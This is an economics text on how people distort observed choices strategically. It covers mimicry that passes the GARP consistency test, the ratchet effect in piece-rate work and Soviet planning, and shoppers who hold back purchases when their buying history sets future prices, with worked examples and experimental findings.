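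Telling her that nobody is recording her behaviour would not shorten her sessions. Her choices are misleading even when they aren't strategic, so an observer who removed every reason for strategic distortion would get an accurate record of what she finds hard to resist.

The users in this model never try to influence what they will see next. A real user who knows her weakness for gripping videos might skip one so that the app stops offering her others like it. This would be a strategic distortion, but it would bring the record closer to what she wants on reflection.

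### Why a careful mimic passes the consistency test

GARP, the consistency test described earlier, can detect some people who are confused or undecided, but not someone who consistently imitates another person's tastes.

A consumer has an income of $100 and the Cobb-Douglas utility function $x_1^{0.7}x_2^{0.3}$, where $x_1$ and $x_2$ are the amounts she buys of two goods. People with Cobb-Douglas utility spend a fixed share of their income on each good whatever the prices, and her share for good 1 is 70 per cent. Suppose she wants an observer to think she cares less about good 1, so she buys what someone who spends 40 per cent on it would buy.

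| Prices of goods 1 and 2 | Naive purchases | Purchases as a mimic |
|---|---|---|
| $1, $1 | 70, 30 | 40, 60 |
| $2, $1 | 35, 30 | 20, 60 |
| $1, $2 | 70, 15 | 40, 30 |

The purchases in the last column satisfy GARP because they are exactly what someone with the utility function $x_1^{0.4}x_2^{0.6}$ would choose. An observer who assumes this is her true utility function will predict that she spends 40 per cent of her income on good 1 when nobody is watching, but she will spend 70 per cent.

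The imitation is expensive. At any prices, it reduces her utility to a fraction

$$\left(\frac{0.4}{0.7}\right)^{0.7}\left(\frac{0.6}{0.3}\right)^{0.3} \approx 0.83$$

of what her naive choices would give her. With this utility function, that is the same as losing 17 per cent of her income, since she would be equally happy with $83 to spend as she liked. She will keep it up only if the observer's mistake is worth more than about $17 to her for every $100 she spends. As with the coffee buyer, a milder distortion is much cheaper. Imitating someone who spends 60 per cent on good 1 costs her about 2 per cent of her income, and imitating someone who spends 50 per cent costs about 8.

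Game theorists have studied the same tactic. In *Imitative Follower Deception in Stackelberg Games* (2019), a leader tries to learn a follower's aims before committing to a strategy, and the follower behaves throughout as if it were another type. The leader can then learn only the best strategy against the type being imitated, which may work very badly against the follower's real type. Signal-processing researchers have also studied agents that deliberately blur these estimates, such as Krishnamurthy's radar that hides its utility function.

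A mimic can give herself away by starting or stopping midway. Suppose she chooses naively in the first week, when both goods cost $1, and buys 70 units of good 1 and 30 of good 2. In the second week the prices are $0.80 and $1.20, and she begins to imitate the 40 per cent type, buying 50 of each. The second basket would also have cost $100 in the first week, so her first basket is revealed preferred to her second. But the first basket would have cost only $92 in the second week, so her second is strictly revealed preferred to her first, which violates GARP.

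Her distortion might also go undetected. If good 1 had instead gone up to $2 in the second week, she would have bought 20 units of it and 60 of good 2. She could no longer have afforded her first basket, so there would be no contradiction, and she would appear to have cut back sharply because of the price. Even a violation would not prove manipulation, since a change of taste or a mistake could produce the same purchases.

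### Changing the stakes

A careful mimic's choices look just like another person's honest ones, so an observer who wants to detect distortion has to vary the incentive to distort and see whether the choices change. An experimenter can truthfully tell a randomly chosen half of her subjects that their choices will affect the terms they get later, and the other half that they won't. She watches both halves equally closely, and on average each has as many people who misunderstand the task or lack self-control, so a difference in their average choices is evidence of strategic distortion. Experiments with a music player and with survey-based prices use this method.

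The Indonesian government, like many others, decides who qualifies for anti-poverty programmes partly by asking households what they own. *The (Lack Of) Distortionary Effects of Proxy-Means Tests*, by Banerjee, Hanna and colleagues, describes a nationwide experiment in which the government took a census of 25 million households and, in randomly selected provinces, added questions about flat-screen televisions and mobile-phone SIM cards. In a separate survey six months later, households in those provinces reported fewer televisions than households elsewhere, though the difference later faded. Actual television sales did not change, and neither did reported or actual ownership of SIM cards.

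A household loses almost nothing by failing to mention a television, but going without one means giving up something it wants. The results therefore fit the idea that people distort when doing so requires little sacrifice. They also suggest that purchase records can stay accurate when survey answers do not, at least when the reward for distorting is no larger than it was here.

De Quidt and colleagues point out that randomization cannot protect against a demand effect that the treatment itself creates. For example, subjects who hear that keen customers will pay more may feign indifference because they think the experimenter expects it. The researchers recommend giving both groups deliberate hints about what the experimenter expects, to see how much of the difference between the groups could be due to demand. When they did this with the typing task, the effect of paying people by results stayed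 between 0.67 and 0.75 standard deviations under the mild hints, so demand could explain very little of it.

Another check is to vary how people who seem keen are treated, charging them more in one group and giving them better service in another. People who distort strategically should understate their interest in the first group and overstate it in the second. Misread instructions or compulsive scrolling should not produce this difference, although eagerness to please might.

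An experimenter can also ask the same person the same questions twice, once when the answers have consequences for her and once when they don't. Comparing the two sets of answers can measure each person's distortion, not just the average. But someone who suspects that the observer will compare her answers has a reason to make them match. The method works only if she believes that the answers meant to have no consequences will never be used against her.

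Members of a good comparison group get what they choose, but nobody uses their choices to set the terms they are offered later. Their choices need consequences because people may not think hard about a choice that changes nothing. Vossler, Doyon and Rondeau (2012), in *Truth in Consequentiality*, ran a field experiment on surveys that ask people to value public goods, with versions ranging from binding payments to no direct financial consequences. The results suggest that people can answer such surveys truthfully, provided they think they have more than a weak chance of influencing policy.

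The experimenter must also keep subjects' trust in the outcome constant. *Shaded Truth under Consequential Risk* considers people who think a survey will influence policy but doubt that the government will deliver what it promises. Someone who would pay $50 for a new park, but sees only a 60 per cent chance that it will be built, will say $30 if she weighs outcomes by their probabilities. That is an honest valuation of the chance, though the paper calls it strategic shading. If the version of a survey with stakes also made delivery seem less certain, the experimenter could mistake subjects' doubts for distortion.

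## The ratchet effect: hiding ability from someone who will raise the bar

Workers on piece rates, who earn a set sum for each item they finish, were distorting their output long before economists had a theory of it. In *The Principles of Scientific Management* (1911), the American engineer Frederick Winslow Taylor complained about "soldiering", slang for working slowly on purpose. He distinguished natural soldiering, which comes from a liking for an easy day, from systematic soldiering, which workers do to stop their employer finding out how fast the work can go. Only systematic soldiering is a strategic distortion, because a worker who soldiers naturally is choosing naively.

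*Competition and the Ratchet Effect* (Charness, Kuhn and Villeval, 2010) reprints two of the workers' accounts that Stanley Mathewson collected in *Restriction of Output among Unorganized Workers* (1931). Workers in one department of a tyre factory pushed their earnings up to $12 a day, and the company immediately cut the rate. They concluded that it would never pay more than $7 a day for the job, and took care not to produce more than $7 worth of work. A woman who had held many kinds of job told Mathewson that the only protection was "never to work at anything like full capacity".

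Workers also policed each other. Cardella and Depew (2016), in *Testing for the Ratchet Effect*, retell Mathewson's story of a man who fitted brass plates in a woodworking plant and could easily fit more than the usual number. His workmates warned him that if the boss noticed, they would all have to match him and the rate would fall. Such stories explain why workers held back, but they can't show by how much, because nobody outside the group knew what it could have produced.

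Soviet factory managers had a similar problem. If a factory beat its target, planners gave it a bonus that year and a higher target the next. Gallier and Sturm (2020), in *The Ratchet Effect in Social Dilemmas*, trace the term "ratchet principle" to Joseph Berliner's 1957 study of these managers. A ratchet is a toothed wheel with a catch that lets it turn in only one direction. The ratchet principle is the observer's habit of using today's performance to set tomorrow's terms. The subject responds by holding back today, which is called the ratchet effect.

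### What a rising target does to a bonus

Martin Weitzman worked out the manager's trade-off in *The "Ratchet Principle" and Performance Incentives* (1980). Suppose a manager earns $1 for every unit above her target, and each year the planner moves the target 30 per cent of the way towards her latest output. One extra unit this year earns her $1. If her output then returns to its usual level, her target will be 0.3 units higher next year than it would have been, 0.21 units higher the year after, then 0.147, and so on. Her lost bonuses add up to $1, so she comes out ahead only because the losses arrive later than the gain.

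If she discounts the future at 10 per cent a year, the lost bonuses are worth 75 cents to her today. The $1 bonus therefore motivates her only as much as a 25-cent bonus would if her target never moved. In general, a bonus of $b$ has the force of

$$b\,\frac{r}{r+\lambda},$$

where $r$ is her discount rate and $\lambda$ is the fraction of the gap that the planner closes each year. A patient manager has the weakest incentive to produce, because she cares most about the targets to come.

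This planner follows a fixed rule and draws no conclusions about the manager. In *Planning under Incomplete Information and the Ratchet Effect* (1985), Xavier Freixas, Roger Guesnerie and Jean Tirole instead model a planner that infers a firm's productivity from its output. Because the planner cannot commit to terms in advance, it then sets whatever terms suit it best. The firm therefore produces less to hide how productive it is.

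### A game in two periods

A simplified version of the laboratory game that Charness and colleagues used shows how this works. A firm rents equipment to a worker, who pays a fee and keeps everything else she earns. (Few real employers charge their workers a fee, but a higher output quota has much the same effect.) Before the fee, an able worker earns 10 if she produces a lot and 7 if she produces little. A less able worker earns 4 if she produces little and nothing if she produces a lot, so she will pay a fee of 2 but will quit if the firm asks for 6.

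The firm can't see who is able. It charges everyone 2 in the first period, observes each worker's output, and then charges her either 2 or 6 in the second. High output reveals that a worker is able, so the firm will charge her 6. Suppose for now that it charges 2 after low output.

| Able worker's plan | First period | Second period | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Produce much in both periods | 10 − 2 = 8 | 10 − 6 = 4 | 12 |
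| Produce little, then much | 7 − 2 = 5 | 10 − 2 = 8 | 13 |

She does better by hiding her ability in the first period. In the second period she produces a lot regardless of what happened in the first, because there is no third period.

The firm knows that able workers think this way. If they all hide their ability, everyone's output is low and the firm learns nothing from it. A fee of 2 brings in 2 from every worker, while a fee of 6 brings in 6 from each able worker and nothing from the rest, who quit. If a quarter of the workers are able, the higher fee averages 1.50 per worker, so the firm keeps the fee at 2 and able workers gain by hiding. The types therefore pool, and each able worker wastes 3 in the first period to hide her ability.

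The two fees bring in the same amount when exactly a third of the workers are able. If more than a third were able and they all hid it, the firm would charge everyone 6. An able worker would then earn only 5 + 4 = 9 by hiding, so she would rather produce a lot from the start. But if every able worker did that, the firm would know that anyone with low output was less able and would charge her 2, which would make hiding worthwhile again.

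The equilibrium lies in between. If 50 of 100 workers are able and 25 of those hide their ability, 75 workers produce little. A third of those 75 are able, so the firm is indifferent between the two fees. It charges 6 after low output a quarter of the time. An able worker who hides can then expect 5, plus a three-quarters chance of 8 and a one-quarter chance of 4, for a total of 12. She would earn the same by producing much, so able workers are indifferent too.

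For any larger share of able workers, the number who hide is half the number of less able workers, because each able worker who hides needs two of them as cover. Hiding therefore becomes rarer as ability becomes more common. It also harms the less able workers, because a quarter of the time the firm responds to low output with a fee that drives them out, even though they were hiding nothing.

The able worker's decision also depends on how likely she is to still be working for the firm in the second period. If that probability is $p$, and she would otherwise earn nothing, she expects $8+4p$ from producing much and $5+8p$ from hiding. Hiding is better only if $p$ is above three quarters.

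Holmstrom's managers had the opposite incentive, because other employers could see their output and would bid for them if it was high. In the two-period game, only the current firm sees the worker's output and no rival bids for her, so a reputation for ability can only cost her money.

### Why the firm can't just promise

Suppose the firm could commit to charging 2 in both periods. An able worker would then earn 8 + 8 = 16 by producing a lot in both periods, but only 13 by hiding her ability in the first, so she would have no reason to hide it. If fewer than a third of the workers are able, this commitment costs the firm nothing, because it would have collected 2 from everyone in each period anyway.

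The firm could do better still with a less generous promise. If it bound itself to charge only 4.50 after high output, an able worker would earn 8 + 5.50 = 13.50 by revealing her ability, slightly more than by hiding it. The firm would collect 4.50 from her in the second period instead of 2. But if the firm could break its promise, it could charge 6 once she had revealed her ability, and she would pay the extra 1.50 rather than lose the job. An able worker who foresees this will hide her ability, leaving both sides worse off than if the firm had been unable to break its promise.

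A written guarantee not to cut a piece rate may not protect workers. Cardella and Depew, drawing on a 1980 study by Clawson, list ways a company can get round such a guarantee without technically breaking it. The company can give the job to new workers at a lower rate, move the old workers to a different job with a worse rate, or reclassify the job so that the guarantee no longer covers it.

Another possibility is to pay for the information up front. In the two-period game, a bonus of slightly more than 1 for high output in the first period would persuade able workers to reveal themselves, even though they knew that the fee would go up. This works because the gap in ability is so large that less able workers would lose money by imitating able ones. *The Dynamics of Incentive Contracts* (Jean-Jacques Laffont and Jean Tirole, 1988) shows why this solution fails when types are close together,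 using the example of a regulator and a firm that knows its own costs. If the regulator pays the firm extra to reveal that its costs are low, a firm with slightly higher costs can imitate it at almost no cost, collect the payment, and leave before the harsher terms take effect. When costs can lie anywhere in a range, no first-period offer gets firms at every cost level to reveal their costs.

### From confusion to strategy in the laboratory

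The earliest of these experiments gave the theory little support. In *The Ratchet Principle in a Principal Agent Game with Unknown Costs* (Chaudhuri, 1997), one subject set a production quota for another in each of two periods. The producer's costs were high or low with equal probability, and only the producer knew which. Producers very often revealed their costs in the first period, although this was not their best strategy, but the subjects who set the quotas frequently failed to use what they had learned. Cardella and Depew find it unsurprising that producers didn't hold back, since high output seldom brought a higher quota. Charness and colleagues suspect that the game was also too complicated and too abstract for people to learn.

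In *Gaming against Managers in Incentive Systems*, Cooper and colleagues (1999) ran an experiment in China with students and with managers who had dealt with planners in their jobs. Some sessions described the game as one between managers and planners, and others left out the labels. Subjects moved towards the pooling equilibrium only gradually, and never completely. They played more strategically at the start when the stakes were five times higher. The labels made managers play more strategically but had little effect on students, which suggests that the managers were drawing on experience that the abstract game did not bring to mind.

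Charness and colleagues simplified the game further. Students from French engineering and business schools played either firms renting out a campus food stand or able workers who rented it, and a computer played the less able workers. The second period counted double. An able worker could expect 69 points in total if she produced a lot in the first period, and 92.5 if she hid her ability and the firm then kept its fee low. A third of the workers were able, which was few enough for pooling to be an equilibrium at these payoffs.

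The students first played five rounds that ended after one period, so high output had no later consequences. In those rounds, able workers in the main version of the experiment chose low output only 4 per cent of the time. When the same people played 20 rounds with a second period, they chose low output in the first period 61 per cent of the time. Misunderstanding the task can't easily explain the change, since they had just shown that they knew which output paid more. Generosity can't easily explain it either, because a worker who saw high output as a favour to the firm would have had more reason to produce it when the firm could return the favour.

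They were right to expect a higher fee. Firms charged the high fee 92 per cent of the time after high output, but only 12 per cent of the time after low output. The workers also differed sharply in ways the average doesn't show. Of the 14 able workers, nine almost always hid their ability once they had got used to the game, four never did, and one chose roughly at random. No single correction would be right for all of them, as with the coffee shop's customers.

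### When workers and firms can go elsewhere

In a second version of the experiment, Charness and colleagues gave each worker two firms to choose from. The rival firm couldn't see what the worker had produced, but it would probably offer the low fee, so her current firm would risk losing her if it asked for more. Able workers chose high output in the first period in all 180 cases. Their current firms still asked for the high fee 30 per cent of the time, but in 174 of the 180 cases at least one firm offered the low fee.

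In a third version, with two workers for every firm, hiding also nearly disappeared, falling to 12 per cent, and one person accounted for more than half of those cases. Here, workers had less to gain from hiding because a firm could offer the job to someone else, and it often charged the high fee even after low output. Given how often firms did each, a worker who produced little had only about a 36 per cent chance that the firm would come back to her first with the low fee, so hiding wasn't worth the earnings she gave up.

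Able workers averaged 104 points a round when firms were plentiful, 80 when each worker had one firm, and 44 when workers were plentiful. The observer gets accurate data when either side has to compete, but workers benefit from revealing their ability only when firms compete for them.

Carmichael and Macleod (2000), in *Worker Cooperation and the Ratchet Effect*, seem to reach the opposite conclusion. They argue that firms in a competitive environment will inevitably cut piece rates when workers start to earn too much, so workers will restrict output and keep good ideas to themselves. The two results may differ because the workers are hiding different things. A talented worker can take her talent to a rival firm, which limits how much her employer can demand of her. But if she is hiding a quicker way to do the job, her employer can teach it to her replacement, so a rival's offer protects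 her much less. Charness and colleagues note that the argument for competition does not apply when workers are hiding how productive the firm's technology is.

Carmichael and Macleod find exceptions where competition is weaker. Their examples of piece rates coexisting with cooperation include cotton spinning in nineteenth-century England and Lincoln Electric, an American maker of welding equipment.

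### Stuffing envelopes

In all of these games, subjects picked an output from a menu, but Cardella and Depew had people do real work. At Texas Tech University, participants stuffed and sealed fundraising letters for the alumni association in two ten-minute periods, at 20 cents a letter. The baseline group, whose rate never changed, averaged 34.6 letters per person in the first period. This gave Cardella and Depew an estimate, which Mathewson lacked, of what people could do when they had no reason to hold back.

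They told a second group that anyone who finished more than 29 letters in the first period would earn only 10 cents a letter in the second. A typical baseline worker finished 34 letters and then about 44. Under the new rule, she would earn $11.20 at that pace, but $14.60 if she stopped at 29 in the first period and then worked normally. The fastest worker had less to gain, because stopping at 29 meant sitting out almost half of the first period. Someone who could finish 54 letters and then 63 would earn $17.10 at full speed and $18.40 by holding back.

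| Condition | Average letters, first period | Share finishing 29 or fewer |
|---|---|---|
| Rate never changes | 34.6 | 24% |
| Rate depends on own output | 29.4 | 71% |
| Rate depends on group's output | 33.5 | 29% |
| Group's output, after talking | 31.7 | 53% |

In the two group conditions, seven people worked at the same time, and all of them faced the lower rate if four or more finished over 29 letters. Each would have preferred to work at full speed while the others held back. When they could not talk, most people worked at full speed, and output was close to the baseline. After three minutes of private conversation, many more stopped at or just below 29. They had no way to enforce an agreement, because they worked behind screens and the experimenter counted the letters in private. Chance could explain the small fall in average output after talking, but it is a much less plausible explanation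 for the rise in the share finishing 29 or fewer.

Cardella and Depew announced the threshold in advance, so their subjects did not have to guess what an employer would infer. The experiment therefore shows that people will hold back when they know the penalty, but not how often they would work it out for themselves. People who held back in the first period were also less productive in the second, probably because they had had less practice. The theory leaves out this effect, which means that hiding an ability for long enough may reduce it.

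### Planting trees

*Measuring Ratchet Effects within a Firm* (Bellemare and Shearer, 2014) studied an ordinary workplace, a company that pays tree planters by the tree and pays more per tree on steep or rocky ground. The manager normally inspects a block of land, sets the rate and keeps to it. For the experiment, the manager told planters there had been no time to inspect a new block. They would start at 16 cents a tree, the rate for a similar block they had worked on before. If their average output over the first two or three days was lower than on the earlier block, the manager would raise the rate, including for trees already planted.

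The manager had in fact chosen pairs of blocks that were equally hard to plant, so the planters could gain by working slowly and making the ground seem harder than it was. Unlike Mathewson's workers, who hid their speed to avoid a cut, the planters were hiding how easy the job was to get a raise. In both cases, the employer would respond to high output by setting less generous terms. The planters did not know they were in an experiment, so they can't have been trying to please the researchers.

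On a block that would take five days, planters each put in about 266 fewer trees a day than on the comparison block, a fall of 15 per cent after Bellemare and Shearer allowed for the weather. On a block that would take ten days, where a higher rate would last longer, the fall was about 572 trees a day, or 31 per cent of the daily number on the comparison block. Bellemare and Shearer also give this fall as 40 per cent, measured against a lower baseline from their statistical model. They estimate a fall of 19 per cent for both blocks together.

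The larger fall on the longer job fits the two-period game, in which a worker gives up more now when the later terms matter more. It also supports Barry Ickes and Larry Samuelson's 1987 proposal to move workers between jobs so that they don't stay to benefit from having made a job look hard. But the experiment had only two pairs of blocks, and before the weather adjustment, output on the short block was only 6 per cent lower, which could easily have been chance.

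Because the manager was looking at average output, each planter could gain from the others' restraint, which was the same problem Cardella and Depew's groups had. On the short block, which had 15 planters, output fell mainly on the second day, after they'd had an evening to talk. On the long block, which had only eight, it fell on the first day.

When the trial ended, the manager raised the rate to 20 cents. Output on the long block recovered but stayed below output on the comparison block, even though planters now earned 25% more per tree. Bellemare and Shearer suggest that planters may have been afraid to show how much they had been holding back, though they may also have been content to earn the same money with less effort.

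Shearer later ran the experiment in reverse, starting planters on an unusually high rate and warning them that it might come down. According to Amouzou Agbe and Shearer (2022), in *Workers responses to piece-rate reductions and increases*, the planters held back while the cut was only a threat and stopped holding back once it had happened. Resentment at the cut would have produced the opposite pattern. The timing fits planters trying to influence the manager's decision until it was made.

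### Harder cases outside the laboratory

Regulators can create the same incentive for companies. A Japanese rule required televisions sold in a future year to be at least as energy efficient as the best model on sale in a base year. Gallier and Sturm describe a 2018 study by Amano and Ohashi, which found that manufacturers held back the efficiency of their televisions so they could keep selling less efficient ones.

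Gallier and Sturm's own experiment shows that people may hold back even when no observer is drawing conclusions about them. Subjects repeatedly decided how much to pay into a common fund, and in some groups no one could pay less than she had in the previous round. Selfish and fully rational players would have contributed the same total with or without this rule. But people in the groups with the rule started with smaller contributions, apparently because they feared being stuck with a generous one while others paid little, and the groups never made up the shortfall.

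Schools that reward teachers for beating a target can have the same problem if good results this year make next year's target harder. Cardella and Depew report that Macartney (2016) found falls in pupils' performance consistent with the drop in teachers' effort that the theory predicts, though test scores measure effort only indirectly. Allen and Lueck (1999) looked for ratcheting in contracts between landowners and tenant farmers and found little evidence of it, but Cardella and Depew think the data may have been unable to reveal it.

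Many field studies start by checking whether targets rise after a good year. Matejka, Mahlendorf and Schäffer (2020), in *The Ratchet Effect*, use a model to show that earlier tests can find a ratchet effect where none exists. A target can rise and still become easier to meet. Suppose a sales manager sells 100 units against a target of 100, then wins a large new customer and sells 120. If the customer stays and her employer raises the target to 110, she can meet it more easily than the old one. Doing well has not hurt her, so she had no reason to hide the new customer.

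Matejka and colleagues therefore propose testing whether good performance makes the next target feel harder. In annual surveys of managers and executives from 2011 to 2019, they found that targets rose after good performance, as earlier researchers had reported. But managers who had done well tended to find their next target easier, so Matejka and colleagues reject the ratchet effect for this group. This pattern was stronger where successful managers knew more than their employers about future performance, where the theory expects them to have most to hide. It was also stronger where the employer could make a more credible long-term commitment.

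## Shoppers who know their purchases set their prices

A shop that records what each customer buys can treat her as the tyre company treated its workers. If she pays $7 without hesitating, it can ask her for $8 next time. Economists call this behaviour-based pricing, setting a customer's price according to what she has bought or refused before. A customer who expects this has a reason to turn down things she wants at prices she would happily pay, just as the able worker in the two-period game has a reason to hold back.

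In *Consumer Privacy and the Market for Customer Information* (2004), Curtis Taylor considered an online firm that can sell its customer list to another firm. If customers don't expect the sale, they buy as usual and the first firm profits. It may even charge unusually high prices at first, because a list of people who paid them is worth more. If customers do expect the sale, they hold back from buying, and the first firm may earn more by keeping its list confidential. Alessandro Acquisti and Hal Varian reached a similar result for a single seller in *Conditioning Prices on Purchase History* (2005). They found that tracking sophisticated customers isn't profitable, but that tracking can be profitable if enough customers are short-sighted or if the seller can offer better service to the people it recognises.

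### Refusing a good offer

In *Price Experimentation with Strategic Buyers* (Loginova and Taylor, 2006), a seller deals twice with the same buyer and can change the price in between. For example, suppose a bakery offers a customer one cake a week for two weeks. A cake is worth $10 to her in good weeks and $5 in other weeks. Her type is $g$, the chance that any week is good. The bakery doesn't know $g$ and thinks every value from 0 to 1 is equally likely. Baking costs it nothing.

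In the second week her purchase can't affect a later price, so she buys if the cake is worth the price to her. The bakery will charge either $10, at which she buys only in a good week, or $5, at which she always buys. It prefers $10 if it thinks $g$ is above one half on average.

Suppose the bakery charges $6 in the first week, and it is a good week for her. Buying the cake gains her $4. But the bakery will take her purchase as a sign that $g$ is high and charge her $10 the next week, which leaves her no gain. If she refuses, it will charge $5, and she will gain $5 if the next week is good too. Refusing is therefore worth $5g$ dollars to her, so she refuses if $g$ is above 0.8, which means that the customers who most often want a cake badly turn it down.

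These refusals make purchases a poor guide to $g$. If everyone chose naively, buyers at $6 would have an average $g$ of 0.67, and refusers would average 0.33. Because the keenest customers also refuse, the averages are instead 0.53 and 0.48. The table shows the bakery's average earnings over the two weeks for three possible first-week prices.

| First-week price | Naive customer | Strategic customer |
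|---|---|---|
| $10 | $10.83 | $7.81 |
| $6 | $8.83 | $7.03 |
| $5 | $10.00 | $10.00 |

If its customers are naive, the bakery should start at $10. It will sell only half as many cakes in the first week as it would at $5, but it will learn enough to make up for that in the second. If they are strategic, it should start at $5, even though everyone will accept that price and the bakery will learn nothing. Loginova and Taylor prove that, in their model, the seller never does best with a first price that yields useful information, as long as strategic buyers accept any price that even the least keen of them would find worthwhile.

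A low-value buyer may refuse such a price, though, to prove that her value is low. Suppose the bakery charges $4, and the cake is worth only $5 to the customer this week. If the bakery thinks that people who refuse $4 are having a poor week, it will charge $5 after a refusal and $10 after a purchase. She would gain $1 by buying and $5g$ dollars on average by refusing, so she refuses if $g$ is above 0.2. The bakery's belief is correct, because a customer having a good week would have to give up $6 now for at most $5 later if she refused.

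The bakery's best reply is to charge $3.75, although nobody values a cake at less than $5. At that price, only customers with a $g$ above a quarter would consider refusing. Their average $g$ would be one half, so the bakery would no longer have a reason to give them a better price, and refusing would gain them nothing. Everyone buys, and the bakery earns $8.75 over the two weeks. The theory doesn't predict whether buyers will signal in this way, because that depends on what each side expects of the other. Even when buyers signal, the seller can sometimes learn about them. Loginova and Taylor give another distribution of tastes for which the seller's best price separates the buyers who are having a good week from those who aren't.

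Loginova and Taylor find that a seller who is optimistic about demand can benefit from promising never to lower the price, because a buyer who knows that no discount is coming has no reason to wait for one. The employer in the two-period game, by contrast, needed to promise not to make the terms harsher. The seller's promise is hard to keep because, once the buyer has refused to buy, both would be better off if the seller broke it.

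### Scores that follow a customer between shops

The bakery knows only about its own cakes. Data brokers combine information about a person, including her purchases, into scores that many firms can buy, such as an estimate of how profitable she will be as a customer. She usually can't see them. Bonatti and Cisternas (2019), in *Consumer Scores and Price Discrimination*, ask what happens when firms use scores like these to set prices. Their model works as follows:

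1. A consumer's willingness to pay, $\theta$, drifts up and down around a long-run average, $\mu$. She knows its current value and the firms don't.
2. She meets one firm after another. Each sets a price $P$, and she chooses a quantity $Q$, which is worth $(\theta-P)Q-Q^2/2$ to her after she has paid.
3. An intermediary records her purchases, with random errors, and adds them to a score. Old purchases fade, so that one made $s$ months ago counts only $e^{-\phi s}$ as much as one made now.
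4. The next firm sees the score but not the purchases behind it, estimates $\theta$, and sets its price.

If no later firm would see her score, she would buy $\theta - P$ units, and a firm that estimated her willingness to pay at $M$ would charge $M/2$. Suppose $\theta$ is 10 and the good is wine. The shop charges $5 a bottle, she buys 5 bottles, and she is $12.50 better off.

Now suppose she worries about her score and buys 2 bottles fewer than she wants at any price. She would buy only 3 at $5, so a shop that expects this earns more by charging $4, and she buys 4. Her purchase now leaves her $16 better off than if she bought nothing. She would have liked 6 bottles at that price and gives up $2 worth of enjoyment by stopping at 4, but she gains more than that from the lower price. The shop cuts its price because she is afraid of what *other* shops will charge her later. Its takings fall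 from $25 to $16, so it loses more than she gains.

According to an earlier draft, *Ratings-Based Price Discrimination* (2017), the average price in the full model lies between a third and a half of $\mu$, compared with exactly half in a one-off sale. As in Argenziano and Bonatti's model, keener consumers cut back more, so a consumer buys less than one extra unit when $\theta$ rises by 1. Her purchases are therefore less informative about her tastes than if she chose naively.

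Tracking also hurts her, because firms charge her more when she wants more. Suppose her willingness to pay is 14 half the time and 6 the other half. A shop that can't tell which charges $5, and she gains an average of $20.50 a visit. A shop that can tell charges $7 or $3, and her average gain falls to $14.50. That $6 loss depends on how far her willingness to pay swings, and would be the same if it swung between 24 and 16. But the benefit from lower average prices grows with her average willingness to pay. Cutting demand by a fifth of that average is worth $3.50 a visit to someone who averages 10, and $14 to someone who averages 20. As a rough illustration, subtracting the $6 loss leaves the first consumer $2.50 worse off and the second $8 better off. Consumers with a high average willingness to pay can therefore gain from being tracked, as Bonatti and Cisternas find, and firms selling to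 them may prefer to know nothing about them.

Only consumers who understand the system get this benefit. Someone who doesn't realise that today's purchase affects tomorrow's price doesn't buy less to keep that price down, so she gives firms no reason to lower their prices. The system only harms her, and the harm grows as the data get better.

### Why firms prefer a long memory, and shoppers a visible score

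Predictions of $\theta$ from a given record are most accurate when old purchases fade from the score at one particular rate. Bonatti and Cisternas show that firms do better with a score that fades more slowly. Accuracy is at its peak at the most accurate rate, so a slightly slower rate reduces it very little. But a score that gives more weight to old purchases is less informative about current tastes, so firms' prices react less to it at first, and consumers have less reason to cut back. Their purchases then reveal more. As in the coffee example, the loss is second order and the gain is first order, though here the firms benefit.

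The slower score works only if firms can commit to it. Once the purchases are on record, each firm would like to weight them in whatever way predicts best. If consumers expect this, they will go back to hiding their preferences. A score is also useless if it never responds to new purchases or discards them immediately.

In *Consumer Scores and Price Discrimination* (2022), a post on the New York Fed's blog, Liberty Street Economics, the two researchers explain why it matters whether consumers can see their scores. A consumer who can see her score knows what price to expect and can refuse one that is too high. If she can't see it, the price is her best evidence about the score. She infers from a high price that firms think she is keen and will keep charging her a lot. She then expects to buy little in future, so a lower future price would save her little, and she has less reason to bring it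 down by buying less now. Firms can charge more because she reacts less to a high price than she otherwise would.

As a result, average prices rise and consumers are worse off. Bonatti and Cisternas find that strategic consumers who cannot see their scores sometimes do worse than naive ones, so knowing that a hidden score exists can be worse than knowing nothing about it.

### A gift card that gets dearer when you buy it

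In *Bargaining with Algorithms*, Porat (2024) tested whether people would really refuse good offers. Participants on an online research platform got $10 in each round and could use it to buy a $10 Walmart gift card. The card cost $7 in the first round, and its price rose by $1 after each purchase and fell by $1 after each refusal. One participant in ten received the outcome of one of their rounds, chosen at random.

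Someone who values the card at $8 would gain $1 by buying it at $7, but the card would then cost $8 in the next round and she would gain nothing. If she refuses, it will cost $6 in the next round and she will gain $2 by buying it then. When one round remains after the current one, anyone who would gain less than $2 from buying now does better by refusing. When more rounds remain, refusing can be worthwhile for others too.

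The analysis covered 1,207 people in seven groups of 170 to 176, after Porat excluded 385 who failed a comprehension test. Four of the groups played one, two, three and four rounds respectively. These participants knew that an algorithm set the prices and that prices might change, but not that their own purchases mattered. Nobody learned which round was the last until it began. Porat could therefore compare people in the same round with the same experience, some of whose choices could still affect a later price and some of whose couldn't. This difference in stakes can separate strategic distortion from confusion.

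In the first round, the two kinds of participant behaved alike. In the second, 45 per cent of those in their last round bought the card, compared with 31 and 27 per cent in the two groups that expected another round. In the third, the figures were 52 and 45 per cent, a difference that could easily have been due to chance.

A fifth group played four rounds after a one-sentence warning that their buying decisions might affect later prices. The warning made no difference in the first round either. In the second round, the purchase rate was 20.5 percentage points lower than among unwarned people in their last round, and in the third it was 11.1 points lower. The difference disappeared in the fourth round, when there were no later prices to affect.

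Some of the people who refused would not have wanted the card at that price anyway. To find out how many gave up something they wanted, Porat asked everyone at the end for the most they would pay, using a random price much like the one in Cason and Plott's card experiment. Among people offered the card for no more than they said it was worth, 55 per cent of those with the warning refused it in the second round, compared with 24 per cent of those without the warning in their last round, who had no strategic reason to refuse. That 24 per cent suggests how much ordinary error there is in the choices or the stated values. Many people valued the card at exactly $5, the middle of the scale, which looks like a guess. The remaining gap of about 31 points is too large to dismiss as error, since both groups answered the same question. Without the warning, the evidence that people gave up worthwhile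 purchases was much weaker.

### Deleting the evidence

Porat gave the last two groups the same warning and, from the second round on, some control over their data. Before making a decision, one group could stop the algorithm from using it, as when a website asks about cookies. The other group could have a decision deleted afterwards. If participants used either option, the price stayed the same.

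Shoppers use these rights best by deleting the record when they buy, to avoid a higher price, and leaving it in place when they refuse, to get a lower one. Porat compared each person's own decisions across the second and third rounds and found that people were 14 percentage points less likely to share their data when they had bought the card. The difference was 20 points for those who decided afterwards and 7 points for those who decided beforehand, though the 7-point difference could have been chance.

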